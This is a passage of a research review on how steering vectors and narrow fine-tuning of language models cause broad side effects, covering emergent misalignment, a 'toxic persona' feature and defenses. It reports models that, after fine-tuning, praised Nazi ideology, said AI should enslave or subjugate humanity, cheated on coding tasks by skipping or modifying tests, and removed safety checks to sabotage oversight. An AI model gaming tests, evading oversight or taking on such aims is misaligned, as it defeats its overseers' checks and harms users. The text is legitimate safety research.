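Each Gemma matrix has 3,432 possible side effects to test, and an ordinary 5% threshold would flag about 170 of them by chance. The researchers used a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged effects to 5%. They also steered along random directions, which changed scores by only about 0.007 points even at 7.5 times the usual strength. The effects ranked similarly in matrices built from separate halves of the prompts, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.86.

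To check the scores, a second judge from a different model family, Qwen-3.6-27B, rescored a sample of replies and agreed closely with the first judge (a rank correlation of 0.93). Agreement with people is less certain. One of the researchers corrected machine-drafted ratings of 20 replies for each of 15 behaviors without seeing the judge's scores. The correlation between these ratings and those scores reached the preset standard of 0.70 for only four behaviors. Correlations ranged from 0.30 to a perfect 1.0 for harmful-intent detection.

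### Hubs of style

Side effects were common in all three models. Steering a source behavior detectably changed the target behavior in 33% of pairs in Gemma-3-4B, 49% in Gemma-3-12B and 50% in Qwen. That is about 22, 32 and 33 side effects per source, respectively. The median detectable effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, but some were much larger, as the table for Gemma-3-4B shows.

| Behavior steered | Behavior affected | Change in score |
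|---|---|---|
| Clear explanation of policy when declining | Initiative | +1.09 |
| Focus on resolving a user's problem | Use of examples | +1.04 |
| Answering minimally | Use of examples | −0.92 |
| Adding security measures to code | Initiative | +0.92 |
| Clear explanation of policy when declining | Teaching prerequisites first | +0.92 |
| Initiative | Use of examples | +0.91 |
| Clear explanation of policy when declining | Punchiness of advertising copy | −0.89 |

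Nearly all of these effects concern how much the model elaborates. Across the full matrices, a single pattern of this kind accounts for about 64% of the variance in each model. When steering raises initiative, it also tends to raise the use of examples and step-by-step teaching, and to lower punchiness and minimal answers. Other sources shift the same group of behaviors in the opposite direction.

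A pattern like this amounts to approximating each entry by a product:

M_ij ≈ a_i × b_j

Here a_i is how strongly source i pushes the model toward elaboration, and b_j is how strongly target j responds to that push. If the approximation were exact, every row would be a multiple of the same profile, and a hub would simply be a source with a large a_i. In the actual matrices, a_i correlates at 0.93 to 0.94 with how much reply length changes when the source is steered. So a behavior can be a hub largely because steering it makes the model's replies longer or shorter.

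The main pattern still accounted for 71 to 76% of the variance after the researchers corrected each score for its usual relationship with reply length, so it isn't simply the judge giving higher scores to longer replies. In ordinary, unsteered replies, the leading pattern accounted for only 9 to 10%, so overlapping definitions among the 67 behaviors don't explain the result either. Steering seems to make behaviors that otherwise vary fairly independently change together.

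The 36 side effects of steering initiative in Gemma-3-4B fit this pattern. They are poor evidence of the kind of leverage that the case for hubs requires, because many of them probably reflect one underlying change in how expansively the model writes. A developer who cares about honesty or harm may place almost no value on that change.

Steering a model toward explaining policy clearly had its strongest measured effects on initiative, teaching style and advertising copy. The behavior sounds like a good upstream target for safety, since a model that can state the principle behind a refusal might apply that principle more widely. Judging by its strongest effects, though, a developer who amplified it to make a model broadly safer would mainly get a more expansive one.

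But elaboration explains only part of the side effects. For 43 to 50% of the detectable side effects, more than half of the effect came from outside the main pattern, and most effects kept their sign after the researchers removed that pattern. Holding the length and detail of replies constant would therefore leave many side effects in place.

The connection between style and safety also depends on the model. The main pattern accounted for 41 to 43% of the combined squared size of the detectable effects on four core safety behaviors in the Gemma models, and 60% in Qwen. Refusal strictness was among the behaviors most tied to elaboration in Qwen but ranked much lower in Gemma, so a developer who steers a model to be more concise would have more reason to retest refusals in Qwen than in Gemma. The hub behaviors also differed among the three models, as they did in the ablation experiments.

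Harmful-intent detection had 9 side effects in Gemma-3-4B, making it the best candidate in this matrix for a leaf safety behavior. If it is a leaf, a developer could strengthen it without changing much else. But Ong and colleagues compared behaviors over their full ranges of steering strength, not at strengths that changed each steered behavior by the same amount, so a behavior that responds weakly to steering would also tend to have few side effects. Most of the prompts also contained nothing harmful to detect, and averaging over all six prompt sets could hide side effects that occur only with suspicious requests. The matrix can't settle whether such effects exist, because differences between prompt sets were much less reproducible than the averages.

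Which behavior a developer steers may matter less than the contrast between hubs and leaves implies. In a simple breakdown of effect sizes, the behavior affected (the target) accounted for 34 to 49% of the variance, and the behavior steered (the source) for only 5 to 15%. Some behaviors shift regardless of which one is steered. Part of this result may come from the design, because the limits on incoherent text led to weaker steering in the most disruptive directions, which would make sources look more alike. Even so, a developer who moves from a hub to a leaf should probably expect a smaller reduction in side effects than the counts of 36 and 9 suggest.

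### Why similar directions don't predict side effects

Measuring a full matrix of side effects takes a lot of compute, so developers would like to predict them from something simpler. The usual shortcut is the cosine similarity between two behaviors' steering directions, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. If the directions are similar, steering toward one behavior should presumably strengthen the other.

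Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it can't account for side effects that depend on which behavior in a pair is steered, as they often do. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose its uncertainty more, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Across the three models, 39, 95 and 53 pairs had effects with opposite signs, or 18 to 26% of the pairs with detectable effects both ways. Nearly all of these opposite signs remained when the researchers tested each pair separately.

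No symmetric measure can predict both effects in these pairs correctly, because it assigns one number to each pair and so predicts the same effect in both directions. Suppose steering A raises B by 0.3 points while steering B lowers A by 0.3. Any nonzero prediction has the wrong sign for one of the two effects. The symmetric prediction with the smallest squared error is their average, zero, which misses both.

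Asymmetry only partly explains why cosine similarity predicts side effects poorly. Ong and colleagues split each matrix into a symmetric part and a remainder, and the symmetric part held roughly 60 to 65% of the total squared size, including self-effects. A perfect symmetric measure could therefore do reasonably well overall. But ordinary cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variance in side effects for behaviors left out of the fitting, and only 1% in Gemma-3-12B. The best of several adjusted versions reached 23%. The best version differed between models, so a developer would need the measured matrix to choose one.

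A common safety check compares a steering direction with the direction for refusal. Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between that similarity and the measured effect on refusal in any of the three models. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) found that the similarity explained at least 85% of the variance in steering's effect on the robustness of refusals in five of six models. The two results may be compatible, because Ong and colleagues scored how strictly a model responded to borderline requests, while Li, Fastowski and colleagues measured how well its refusals held up under pressure. High similarity is a good reason to investigate, but low similarity doesn't establish that steering is safe.

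Other simple statistics are little better as predictors. Bas and Novak tested whether steering works best when the model's activations for examples that show a behavior are far from its activations for examples that don't. Across their 50 behaviors, the correlation was −0.045, practically zero. That test measured self-effects, the effects of steering on the targeted behavior, so even the intended result is hard to predict from the vectors.

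### Forecasting from unsteered text

Ong and colleagues developed a forecast that treats the source and the target differently. It needs only 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary replies per model, with activations recorded at the injection layer, where steering would be applied, and at a readout layer four or five layers later. The judge scores these replies on all 67 behaviors.

The first step is to train a probe for each target behavior j. The probe is a list of numbers, r_j, used to predict the judge's score for that behavior from the activations at the readout layer. A probe only has to detect the behavior in ordinary text, so even behaviors that can't be steered have one.

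In the second step, the researchers fitted a matrix W, which they call a propagation map, to predict the activations at the readout layer from those at the injection layer. The map is an approximation, because real layers do more than a single matrix multiplication. The map explained about 90% of the variance in later activations in the Gemma models but only 52% in Qwen.

The forecast combines the two. Steering adds the direction v_i at the injection layer. According to the map, this becomes a change of Wv_i at the readout layer. The probe then converts that change into a predicted change in score:

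M̂_ij = (Wv_i) · r_j

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products (the inner product). A positive sum predicts that steering will strengthen the target, and a negative sum predicts that steering will weaken it.

An invented example shows how the forecast can handle asymmetry. Suppose the activations have two dimensions and W leaves them unchanged. The steering directions are (1, 0) for thoroughness and (−0.3, 0.95) for disclosing uncertainty, and the probes are (1, 0) and (0.4, 1), respectively. Steering toward thoroughness then changes the score for disclosing uncertainty by 1 × 0.4 + 0 × 1 = 0.4. Steering toward disclosure changes the thoroughness score by −0.3 × 1 + 0.95 × 0 = −0.3. The cosine similarity of the two steering directions is about −0.3 regardless of which behavior is steered, so it has the wrong sign for the first effect.

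The researchers tested the method by predicting each source's effects without using any of that source's measured effects. Among the 10% of effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the sign right 68% of the time in Gemma-3-4B, 78% in Gemma-3-12B and 71% in Qwen. Always guessing the more common sign would have been right 50 to 58% of the time.

That is a fairly weak baseline, though. On its own largest predictions, cosine similarity got the sign right 66, 75 and 67% of the time, and its differences from the forecast were small enough to be due to chance. The forecast had a clearer advantage in ranking all of a source's side effects from most suppressed to most amplified. Its rank correlations with the measured effects were 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. Measurement noise would limit even a perfect forecast to about 0.83 to 0.91, so this one still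 misses most of the predictable structure. These correlations cover only the 37 to 46 targets with reliable probes. Across all 67 targets, the forecast's correlations fell to between 0.22 and 0.30.

Most of the error seems to come from the probes. Replacing the map's prediction with the actual change in activations after steering noticeably improved the correlations only in Gemma-3-12B. A probe learns which activations accompany a behavior in ordinary text, but steering can produce activations that never occur in ordinary text.

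The method is less useful for predicting which behaviors will change most. When Ong and colleagues used it to pick five targets for each source, 25 to 34% of the picks were among the largest effects. Picking the five targets that had responded most to other sources raised this to 42 to 54%. A developer who has measured part of a matrix would probably do better to choose what to test by each target's past sensitivity and use the forecast to predict the direction of the change. A developer with no steering data has only the forecast. At its most selective setting, it identified only about a fifth of the largest effects, though it got the sign right for at least 90% of those.

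The same map may also help to find hubs. The length of Wv_i measures how large the steering change has become by the readout layer. Across sources, this length correlated with total side effects at 0.51, 0.79 and 0.65 in the three models, partly because the researchers steered some sources more strongly than others. After they controlled for strength, the correlations fell to 0.27, 0.60 and 0.56, and the first was no longer clearly different from chance. A developer could use this length to decide which candidates to measure first.

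### Side effects on safety tests

Relatively few of the 67 behaviors are ones a safety team would treat as failures. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark first released in September 2025 as SteeringControl, measures side effects on tests more relevant to safety. Its 18 datasets fall into nine groups: refusal, reasoning, explicit bias, implicit bias, two kinds of hallucination (contradicting a supplied text and making unsupported claims), social behaviors (such as sycophancy), epistemic integrity and normative judgment. The last two include common misconceptions, everyday morality and political views.

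The researchers steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B toward less refusal, less bias or less hallucination. They compared five methods, two that ablate a direction and three that add one. For each combination they calculated two numbers. If y is the score on a dataset before steering and y′ the score afterward, then

Effectiveness = average of (y′ − y) / (1 − y) over the target datasets

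Entanglement = √(average of (y′ − y)² over all other datasets)

Effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieved, so a rise from 80 to 90% counts as 0.5. Entanglement combines an intervention's effects on other behaviors into one number that measures how broad the intervention is. Because the effects are squared, the number doesn't show whether they were good or bad. If one unrelated score rises by 6 points and another falls by 8, entanglement is about 7 points, the same as if both had fallen by those amounts.

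Whichever behavior the researchers steered, social behaviors and normative judgment changed most. Their average entanglement was above 10% in Llama and about 5% in the other two models, while reasoning stayed below 2% in all three. This fits Ong and colleagues' finding that the size of a side effect depends largely on which behavior is affected. A developer who tests a steered model only on reasoning will therefore usually miss the damage, much as happened with the warmth training that Ibrahim and colleagues studied.

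Steering lowered scores on social behaviors by up to 76%, and steering against refusal lowered scores on commonsense morality by up to 26%. The most consistent effects of removing refusal were increases in sycophancy and in attempts to prolong the conversation. Removing refusal also severely worsened explicit bias and moral judgment in Llama, but hardly affected them in Qwen. Refusal therefore looks like a hub for social behavior in all three models, but a hub for morality or bias in only some of them.

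These figures show what goes wrong when refusal is lost. They are a weaker guide to what a developer would gain by strengthening it, because strengthening needn't have the opposite effects. Siu and colleagues didn't test strengthening refusal because earlier work had found that it makes models refuse everything, and because their unsteered models already complied with fewer than 5% of harmful requests.

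The experiments on hallucination and bias test changes that a safety team would want. Steering against hallucination shifted political views by as much as 25% to the right or 28% to the left, depending on the model, a side effect that would be hard to predict from the names of the two behaviors. Steering against bias closed at most 20% of the gap to a perfect score. Reducing implicit bias sometimes worsened explicit bias, so bias, like sycophancy, is not a single behavior.

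Side effects also depended on the steering method. In Llama, one method that reduced unsupported claims also reduced contradictions of a supplied text, while another method meant to reduce unsupported claims made those contradictions more common.

The researchers also normally rejected any direction that changed the model's predictions too much on ordinary prompts. Without this filter, steering against refusal or hallucination was more effective, but entanglement often more than doubled. Steering only when a prompt resembled the intended cases reduced the side effects again, except in the experiments on bias.

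Siu and colleagues also compare methods by dividing effectiveness by entanglement, but a weak intervention can have a high ratio because it leaves everything nearly unchanged. For refusal, the two ablation methods scored between 4.6 and 9.7, apart from one case where no direction passed the filter. For bias, one of the other methods had similar ratios, 7.1 in Gemma and 8.4 in Qwen, even though it did little to reduce bias.

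### When steering misses its target

All of these comparisons assume that the self-effect is real, meaning that a better score on the target reflects a change in the intended behavior. In a 2025 workshop paper, *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, Raedler, Li and colleagues found that this assumption can fail when models are steered away from social stereotypes. Steering suppressed stereotypical outputs as intended in pretrained models, which had only the initial training on text, but mostly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned models. Aggregate scores hid this difference.

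The finding is troubling because nearly all models in use have been fine-tuned. Raedler and colleagues hypothesize that fine-tuning concentrates a model's activations along fewer directions, so that behaviors share more of them and steering becomes less precise. Their study covers only one kind of behavior, and the problem isn't universal, since Khindkar and Povarova's selective ablations worked in a fine-tuned model.

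A more recent study of bias shows in detail how a score can improve for the wrong reason. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, examined BBQ, a widely used test that asks questions about people from different social groups. In its ambiguous questions, the text doesn't contain the answer, so the correct response is "unknown." The bias score for these questions is a product:

bias score = share of questions answered × (2p − 1)

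Here p is the share of those answers that follow the stereotype, and a question counts as answered only if the model chooses something other than "unknown." A model that always says "unknown" scores zero. Zero is the right score for ambiguous questions, but a developer who sees the score fall can't tell whether the model has become less inclined to stereotype or less willing to answer.

In Qwen2.5-7B, steering against bias lowered this score in all 11 categories of the test. For questions about age, it fell from 0.34 to 0.10, while the share of questions answered fell from 98% to 65%. BBQ also has questions whose text does settle the answer, and its score for those ignores "unknown" responses. On that score, bias fell in only 8 categories and rose slightly for age. When the researchers checked 1,500 such questions in six categories, steering had turned 20.8% of the responses into "unknown,"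 which was always the wrong answer.

The intervention that seemed to target bias had therefore also changed how often the model answered, which could affect far more of its behavior than stereotyping. Across 99 combinations of model, category and settings, answering less often explained more than half of the apparent improvement in 17% and all of it in 11%. In Llama-3.2-3B, by contrast, steering hardly changed how often the model answered in most categories, and bias fell in all six categories tested. A developer can detect the problem by also measuring how often the model answers, including on questions it should answer.

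## Fine-tuning experiments in which narrow training changes broad behavior

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow behavior often changes other behaviors too. The clearest evidence is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task produces broadly harmful behavior. If fine-tuning changed only the targeted behavior, leaf interventions would be easy to make and there would be little need to worry about hubs.

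### Insecure code and harmful answers

In the original experiment, reported in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code and their answers. Each answer consisted of code with a security flaw, with no comment or warning. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks, while the original model rarely did.

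The researchers then asked both models open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o also judged each answer for harm and coherence, and the researchers discarded the incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original never did. In some answers, the fine-tuned model praised Nazi ideology or said AI should enslave humans. GPT-4.1, a newer model, reached about 50% after fine-tuning, while weaker models hardly showed the effect.

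Fine-tuning on secure code in the same format didn't produce this behavior, so the flaws matter, but they aren't sufficient. The same insecure code didn't make the model broadly misaligned when the user in the training examples had asked for it, for instance for educational purposes. The request changes what the code implies about whoever supplied it, so Betley and colleagues suspect that the model learns from the apparent intent behind the answers.

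"Emergent Misalignment" also compared the models trained on insecure code with models trained to stop refusing harmful requests. The second group complied with harmful requests but didn't become broadly misaligned, while the insecure-code models usually kept refusing explicit harmful requests. The hub that insecure-code training changed was therefore probably not refusal, even though refusal has wide effects in many steering experiments.

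Safety training isn't the cause either, since a Qwen model that had only been pretrained also gave misaligned answers after fine-tuning on insecure code. This result is harder to interpret because the model answered every question with code and the researchers had to embed their questions in a programming task. Some answers could count as both insecure code and malice.

### Bad advice and the toxic persona

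In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI looked for the cause inside the model. They first tested whether the effect was specific to code. GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight domains, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training on wrong answers in any domain made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, but training on correct answers didn't. One model trained only on bad car advice suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice, and it is also harder to catch when screening training data by eye.

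Reinforcement learning, where the model receives a score for each answer instead of text to imitate, had a similar effect on OpenAI's o3-mini. Because a score carries very little information about how to be malicious, Wang and colleagues take this result as a sign that the model already has some representation of general misalignment, which the training only has to strengthen.

To find features that cause misalignment, researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations. They gave the model 44 prompts that might bring out misaligned answers, both before and after fine-tuning, and ranked the features by how much their average activation rose. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features. For the most promising ones, they adjusted the steering strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent, and kept the ten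 that caused the most misalignment.

Wang and colleagues chose these ten features because adding them raises misalignment, so subtracting them is a more informative test. Subtracting them from the activations of fine-tuned models made those models less misaligned. They call the feature with the strongest effect the toxic persona feature. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in conversations it responds to prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards by assigning the model a role. The change in this feature's activation alone separated every misaligned model in their main comparison from every aligned one.

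One explanation starts with pretraining, where a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters, including nasty ones. Fine-tuning on insecure code or bad advice strengthens a nasty character because doing so makes the training data more probable. That character also recommends crimes and insults people, so the model starts doing those things too. If this explanation is right, the character is a hub, and training on a leaf behavior can change it.

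*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) offers some support for the role of pretraining, from a small artificial setting where researchers control everything the model learns. Training the model on a misaligned variant of a hard task also affected its behavior on other tasks, by about 20% as much as on the trained task. The effect on other tasks rose to about 37% when the pretraining data contained more of the misaligned variant.

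However, the toxic persona feature doesn't control everything. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm, satire or fiction. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend illegal acts more often without making it less accurate, while steering with a satire feature reduced its accuracy. Different training sets also activated different mixtures of the ten features, and insecure code had the most distinctive mixture. A developer who suppressed only the toxic persona feature could easily leave other parts of the problem in place.

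### Where the harm spreads

The damage is broad but far from uniform. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tried to predict from the original model which prompts would get harmful answers after fine-tuning. They used 822 real user prompts that a malicious model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. For each one they computed

distance = 1 − cos(h, c)

where h is the original model's activation for the prompt and c is its average activation over the fine-tuning prompts. Prompts closer to the training data got more malicious answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. These figures flatter the method a little, because the researchers averaged malice over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer for each combination. *What Shapes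 Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) also found that activations from before fine-tuning help to predict where the misalignment appears.

The format of the training data strongly affects how much broad misalignment narrow training causes. When Li and colleagues presented the same content as code instead of conversation or advice, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. Betley and colleagues found that their insecure-code models gave more misaligned answers when asked to answer in the form of a Python string. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on sequences full of numbers such as 666 and 911, generated by a model that had been told to be evil. The resulting misalignment was strongest on questions worded like the training prompts. A test that uses only ordinary questions may therefore understate how far the effects of narrow training have spread.

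Li and colleagues also question whether there is a single hub. They extracted a misalignment direction from each fine-tuned model. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from the models trained on bad medical advice and bad financial advice were similar, with an average cosine of 0.77. The directions from the medical-advice and insecure-code models were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical-advice model made it more misaligned. If the two models shared a hub, this should have made it less misaligned.

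This is hard to reconcile with a toxic persona feature that was active in every misaligned version of GPT-4o, including the one trained on insecure code. The models differ, and that may fully explain the discrepancy. Two fine-tuned models could also share one feature while most of the change in their activations lies elsewhere. In either case, a developer who finds a hub using one dataset can't assume it is the right target for problems caused by another dataset.

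The effects of some narrow training generalize only partially. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of cheating on coding tasks, such as skipping or modifying tests. They also examined a version of o3-mini that had learned during reinforcement learning to cheat on about 80% of its programming tasks, because the grader didn't detect it. This kind of cheating is called reward hacking. Both models scored 0% on the main misalignment test.

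But compared with versions that hadn't learned to cheat, both models more often gave confident answers to questions that required tools they didn't have, and they were more likely to sabotage oversight, for example by removing safety checks while making a system more efficient. GPT-4o also invented more facts, though o3-mini didn't. Learning to reward hack therefore changed other behaviors, mostly other forms of dishonesty, and the standard test would have detected none of these changes. Whether reward hacking can also cause broad misalignment seems to depend on the setup, since Betley and colleagues cite another study in which it did.

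Training on errors in human writing caused less misalignment than training on errors in synthetic data. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written material, including functions with security flaws and wrong answers to math questions. Misaligned answers appeared only when the model also became somewhat incoherent. With incoherence held below 5%, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned. Harmless human writing had nearly the same effect as flawed writing, and neither changed the toxic persona feature much, so this is probably a different phenomenon from the misalignment caused by synthetic data. Incoherence and misalignment both fell when GPT-4o lightly reworded the human answers before training, so the cause may be partly that the original text was unlike what the model would write.

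A version of GPT-4o without safety training was easier to make misaligned. It gave misaligned answers 7% of the time before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on harmless human writing raised that rate to as much as triple. Most of the increase was in the few areas where the model had already behaved badly.

The proportion of bad examples matters too. In synthetic datasets of 6,000 examples, mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. A few errors in an otherwise sound dataset are therefore less worrying than consistent errors, at least for the behaviors these tests cover.

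### Links formed by earlier training

If characters learned in pretraining link behaviors together, changing a model's training text should create new links. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Behavioral Couplings*. They invented three characters, each with two unrelated behaviors. One character explains science in the manner of a rubber duck and discourages human friendships. For each character, they generated 1,000 documents, such as encyclopedia entries and news articles, and mixed them with an equal amount of ordinary web text. They trained a model to predict the next word in this mixture, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only the character's first behavior.

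Exposure to the documents alone produced neither behavior, and fine-tuning without them produced only the first. When fine-tuning followed the documents, the second behavior also appeared, in 23 to 93% of answers across the three characters and two models, Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B. A model fine-tuned only to express an interest in quantum research began to say that it wanted to subjugate humanity.

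Links can also form a chain. The researchers wrote more documents that paired each second behavior with a third, without describing the first and third together. Fine-tuning on the first behavior then produced the third. They also reversed the original experiment by fine-tuning on the second behavior and checking for the first. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-9B.

| First behavior | Second behavior | Third behavior, after training on the first | First behavior, after training on the second |
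|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the owl as favorite animal | Naming the acacia as favorite tree | 100% | 100% |
| Interest in quantum research | Aim of conquering humanity | 71% | 97% |
| Explaining science like a rubber duck | Discouraging human friendships | 64% | 0% |

The last row is asymmetric, like many of the pairs in steering experiments. Hahm and colleagues suggest that the serious tone of the examples used to train the model against friendships may have worked against the rubber-duck style.

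The links were also fairly specific. Fine-tuning the model on a similar behavior, such as an interest in chemistry instead of quantum research, produced the linked behavior in at most 10% of answers. However, some documents did more than mention two traits together. The instructions for generating the owl documents stated that a preference for owls and acacias distinguishes the character, and that anyone who prefers another animal also prefers another tree. A model that learned this rule would behave as the model in the experiment did. Ordinary pretraining text is rarely so explicit, so the study shows that such links can form but gives little idea of how common they are.

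The result is still a problem for anyone who relies on a cross-effect matrix. The documents had changed how fine-tuning on one behavior would affect another, but both behaviors still scored zero, so a developer who had measured the matrix before this stage of training would have no reason to measure it again. Prompting can still reveal signs of the change, and it takes much less compute than fine-tuning. When the model was prompted to show the first behavior, the second appeared in 45 to 56% of answers.

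Steering toward the first behavior also produced the second, in up to 60 to 90% of answers at the best settings. The researchers then removed the component that the steering direction shared with the second behavior's direction, but the second behavior still appeared in up to 60 to 80% of answers. As in Park and colleagues' work on harm directions, making two directions perpendicular didn't separate the behaviors.

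A leaf intervention worked when Hahm and colleagues used unlearning to remove the second behavior before fine-tuning on the first. The first behavior appeared as usual, and the second stayed at 0%. The researchers could do this only because they already knew which behavior to remove.

### Changes inside the model after ordinary training

Most fine-tuning is for ordinary tasks. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) trained separate copies of Gemma 3 1B on logical inference, math word problems, refusing harmful requests and using software tools. The activations before and after training looked nearly the same, with cosine similarities of at least 0.96. But after training on inference, the similarity between the old and new sparse autoencoder features was only 0.56 at layer 22 of 26.

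To find which features had changed, Chopra identified the main directions in which training had moved the activations. He then pushed the original model's activations along those directions and recorded which features switched on or off. Features related to programming made up 40% of the most affected features at layer 22 after training on inference, and 25% after training on math, although neither task involves code.

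Those percentages represent 4 of 10 features and 5 of 20. Chopra also concludes that refusal training disrupts early layers more than late ones, based on finding 30 affected features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. But the analysis lists ten features for each unusual direction, so these totals mostly reflect how many directions it flagged. He also didn't test behavior, and a programming feature can change without making the model worse at programming. The study is decent evidence that narrow training has wide effects inside a small model, but it doesn't provide values for a cross-effect matrix.

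### Training the narrow behavior alone

Broad misalignment might be unavoidable once a model has learned to give bad advice. If so, there would be no isolated leaf behavior to target. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) tests ways of separating the narrow behavior from the broad one.

Soligo and colleagues (2026) argue that training tends to produce general misalignment because it requires a smaller change to the weights than misalignment in one domain and is more stable. A developer who wants only the narrow behavior therefore has to penalize general misalignment during training.

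One way to do this is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the fine-tuned model gives each possible next word x the probability P(x), and the original gives it Q(x), the divergence is

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x))

with the sum running over all words. It is zero when the two models agree. Suppose there are only two possible words, to which the original gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the fine-tuned model gives 0.5 each. The divergence is then about 0.51. The training minimizes

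total loss = ordinary loss + λ × KL

where the ordinary loss measures how poorly the model predicts the training answers and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Kaczér and colleagues set λ to 0.1.

Ideally, the penalty would limit changes only outside the trained domain. But Kaczér and colleagues calculate the divergence on the training data, so their penalty also limits the narrow change that fine-tuning is meant to produce.

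Their best alternative keeps the loss unchanged and adds 5% harmless examples to the training data. They favor answers to which an aligned model assigns high probability and several deliberately misaligned models assign low probability. A model that drifted toward general malice would predict these answers badly, so training no longer favors that drift. They also leave out refusals because including them had made the trained model less coherent.

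The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions, and the second is the percentage in the trained domain.

| Harmful training data | No defense | KL penalty | Selected harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0 / 51.6 | 0.4 / 25.7 | 0.3 / 52.8 |
| Legal advice | 25.3 / 22.7 | 2.2 / 8.7 | 0.8 / 21.7 |
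| Medical advice | 19.8 / 51.7 | 1.6 / 35.8 | 1.5 / 52.4 |
| Security advice | 26.3 / 16.8 | 2.0 / 6.6 | 1.3 / 18.2 |

The KL penalty cut broad misalignment by at least 90% on every dataset, but it also cut the narrow behavior by 31 to 62%. The selected examples cut broad misalignment by 94% on average and left the narrow behavior about as strong as before. So a model can learn to give bad medical advice without becoming generally malicious, which means bad advice can be a leaf behavior, depending on what else is in the training data.

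Each figure comes from a single training run, and the general test has eight questions in three formats. Misbehavior those questions don't test for, such as the deception that followed reward hacking, could have persisted. Still, the gap between the columns is probably too large to be due to chance.

Another drawback of the KL penalty is that it can keep a model from learning the task it is being trained on. Kaczér and colleagues trained models on arithmetic in which the symbols had swapped meanings, so that a plus sign might stand for division. Accuracy was 30 to 38% with ordinary fine-tuning and at most 1% with the penalty. The penalty did not reduce accuracy on questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, where models scored 45% with it and 42% without. It seems to be a problem mainly when a task contradicts something the original model does confidently.

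The protection may not last, either. Kaczér and colleagues cite a finding by Soligo and colleagues that the misalignment spreads again after a little more training without the penalty. Adjusting the pace of training doesn't look like a substitute for the penalty. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tested 29 learning schedules on one model and dataset, and none improved broad alignment while fitting the training data equally well.

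### From reaching a hub to targeting one

It is now well established that narrow training can change a hub behavior, at least when the training data is synthetic and its errors are consistent. It doesn't follow that hubs are the best place to intervene. Emergent misalignment shows that changing a hub for the worse harms many other behaviors, so a developer could reasonably conclude that hubs are best left alone.

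The strongest evidence for targeting the hub is how little training Wang and colleagues needed to reverse the misalignment. They took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it for 35 steps, or roughly 120 examples, on either secure code or correct health advice. Only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned after training on secure code, and 0.5% after training on health advice. Health advice has nothing to do with programming, so training on it presumably changed something that the model's answers on different topics share. A general repair that needs so few examples would be very useful to a developer who doesn't know which narrow dataset caused a problem.

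But after the second round of training, the model that had seen health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one that had seen secure code. Training on the leaf behavior therefore repaired the broad behavior at least as well, and the narrow behavior better. The general repair was also incomplete, since on a wider set of tests some kinds of misbehavior hadn't returned to their original levels after 180 steps.

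Less evidence supports steering against the toxic persona feature as a safety intervention. Wang and colleagues checked that the steered models stayed coherent, but they didn't measure most of the behaviors developers would want to preserve. Several of the ten features that control misalignment are also active on satire and fiction, so suppressing them might well make a model worse at writing villains or jokes. The possible gain is also small for a model that isn't already misaligned, since GPT-4o scored close to zero on the misalignment test before fine-tuning.

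The feature may be more useful as a warning. When Wang and colleagues mixed bad code or health advice into otherwise correct training data, the feature's activation rose substantially with as little as 5% bad examples, while measured misalignment was still 0%. It also rose in the version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on coding tests, even though that model passed the misalignment test. A developer could track the feature during a narrow fine-tuning run and inspect the data if its activation rises, without intervening on the hub.

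## Interventions aimed at a model's character and values

Fine-tuning sometimes changes a model's character by accident, and several research groups have tried to deliberately change or preserve it. Character is an obvious candidate for a hub, since a dishonest or reckless model will presumably behave that way on most subjects.

### Persona vectors and preventative steering

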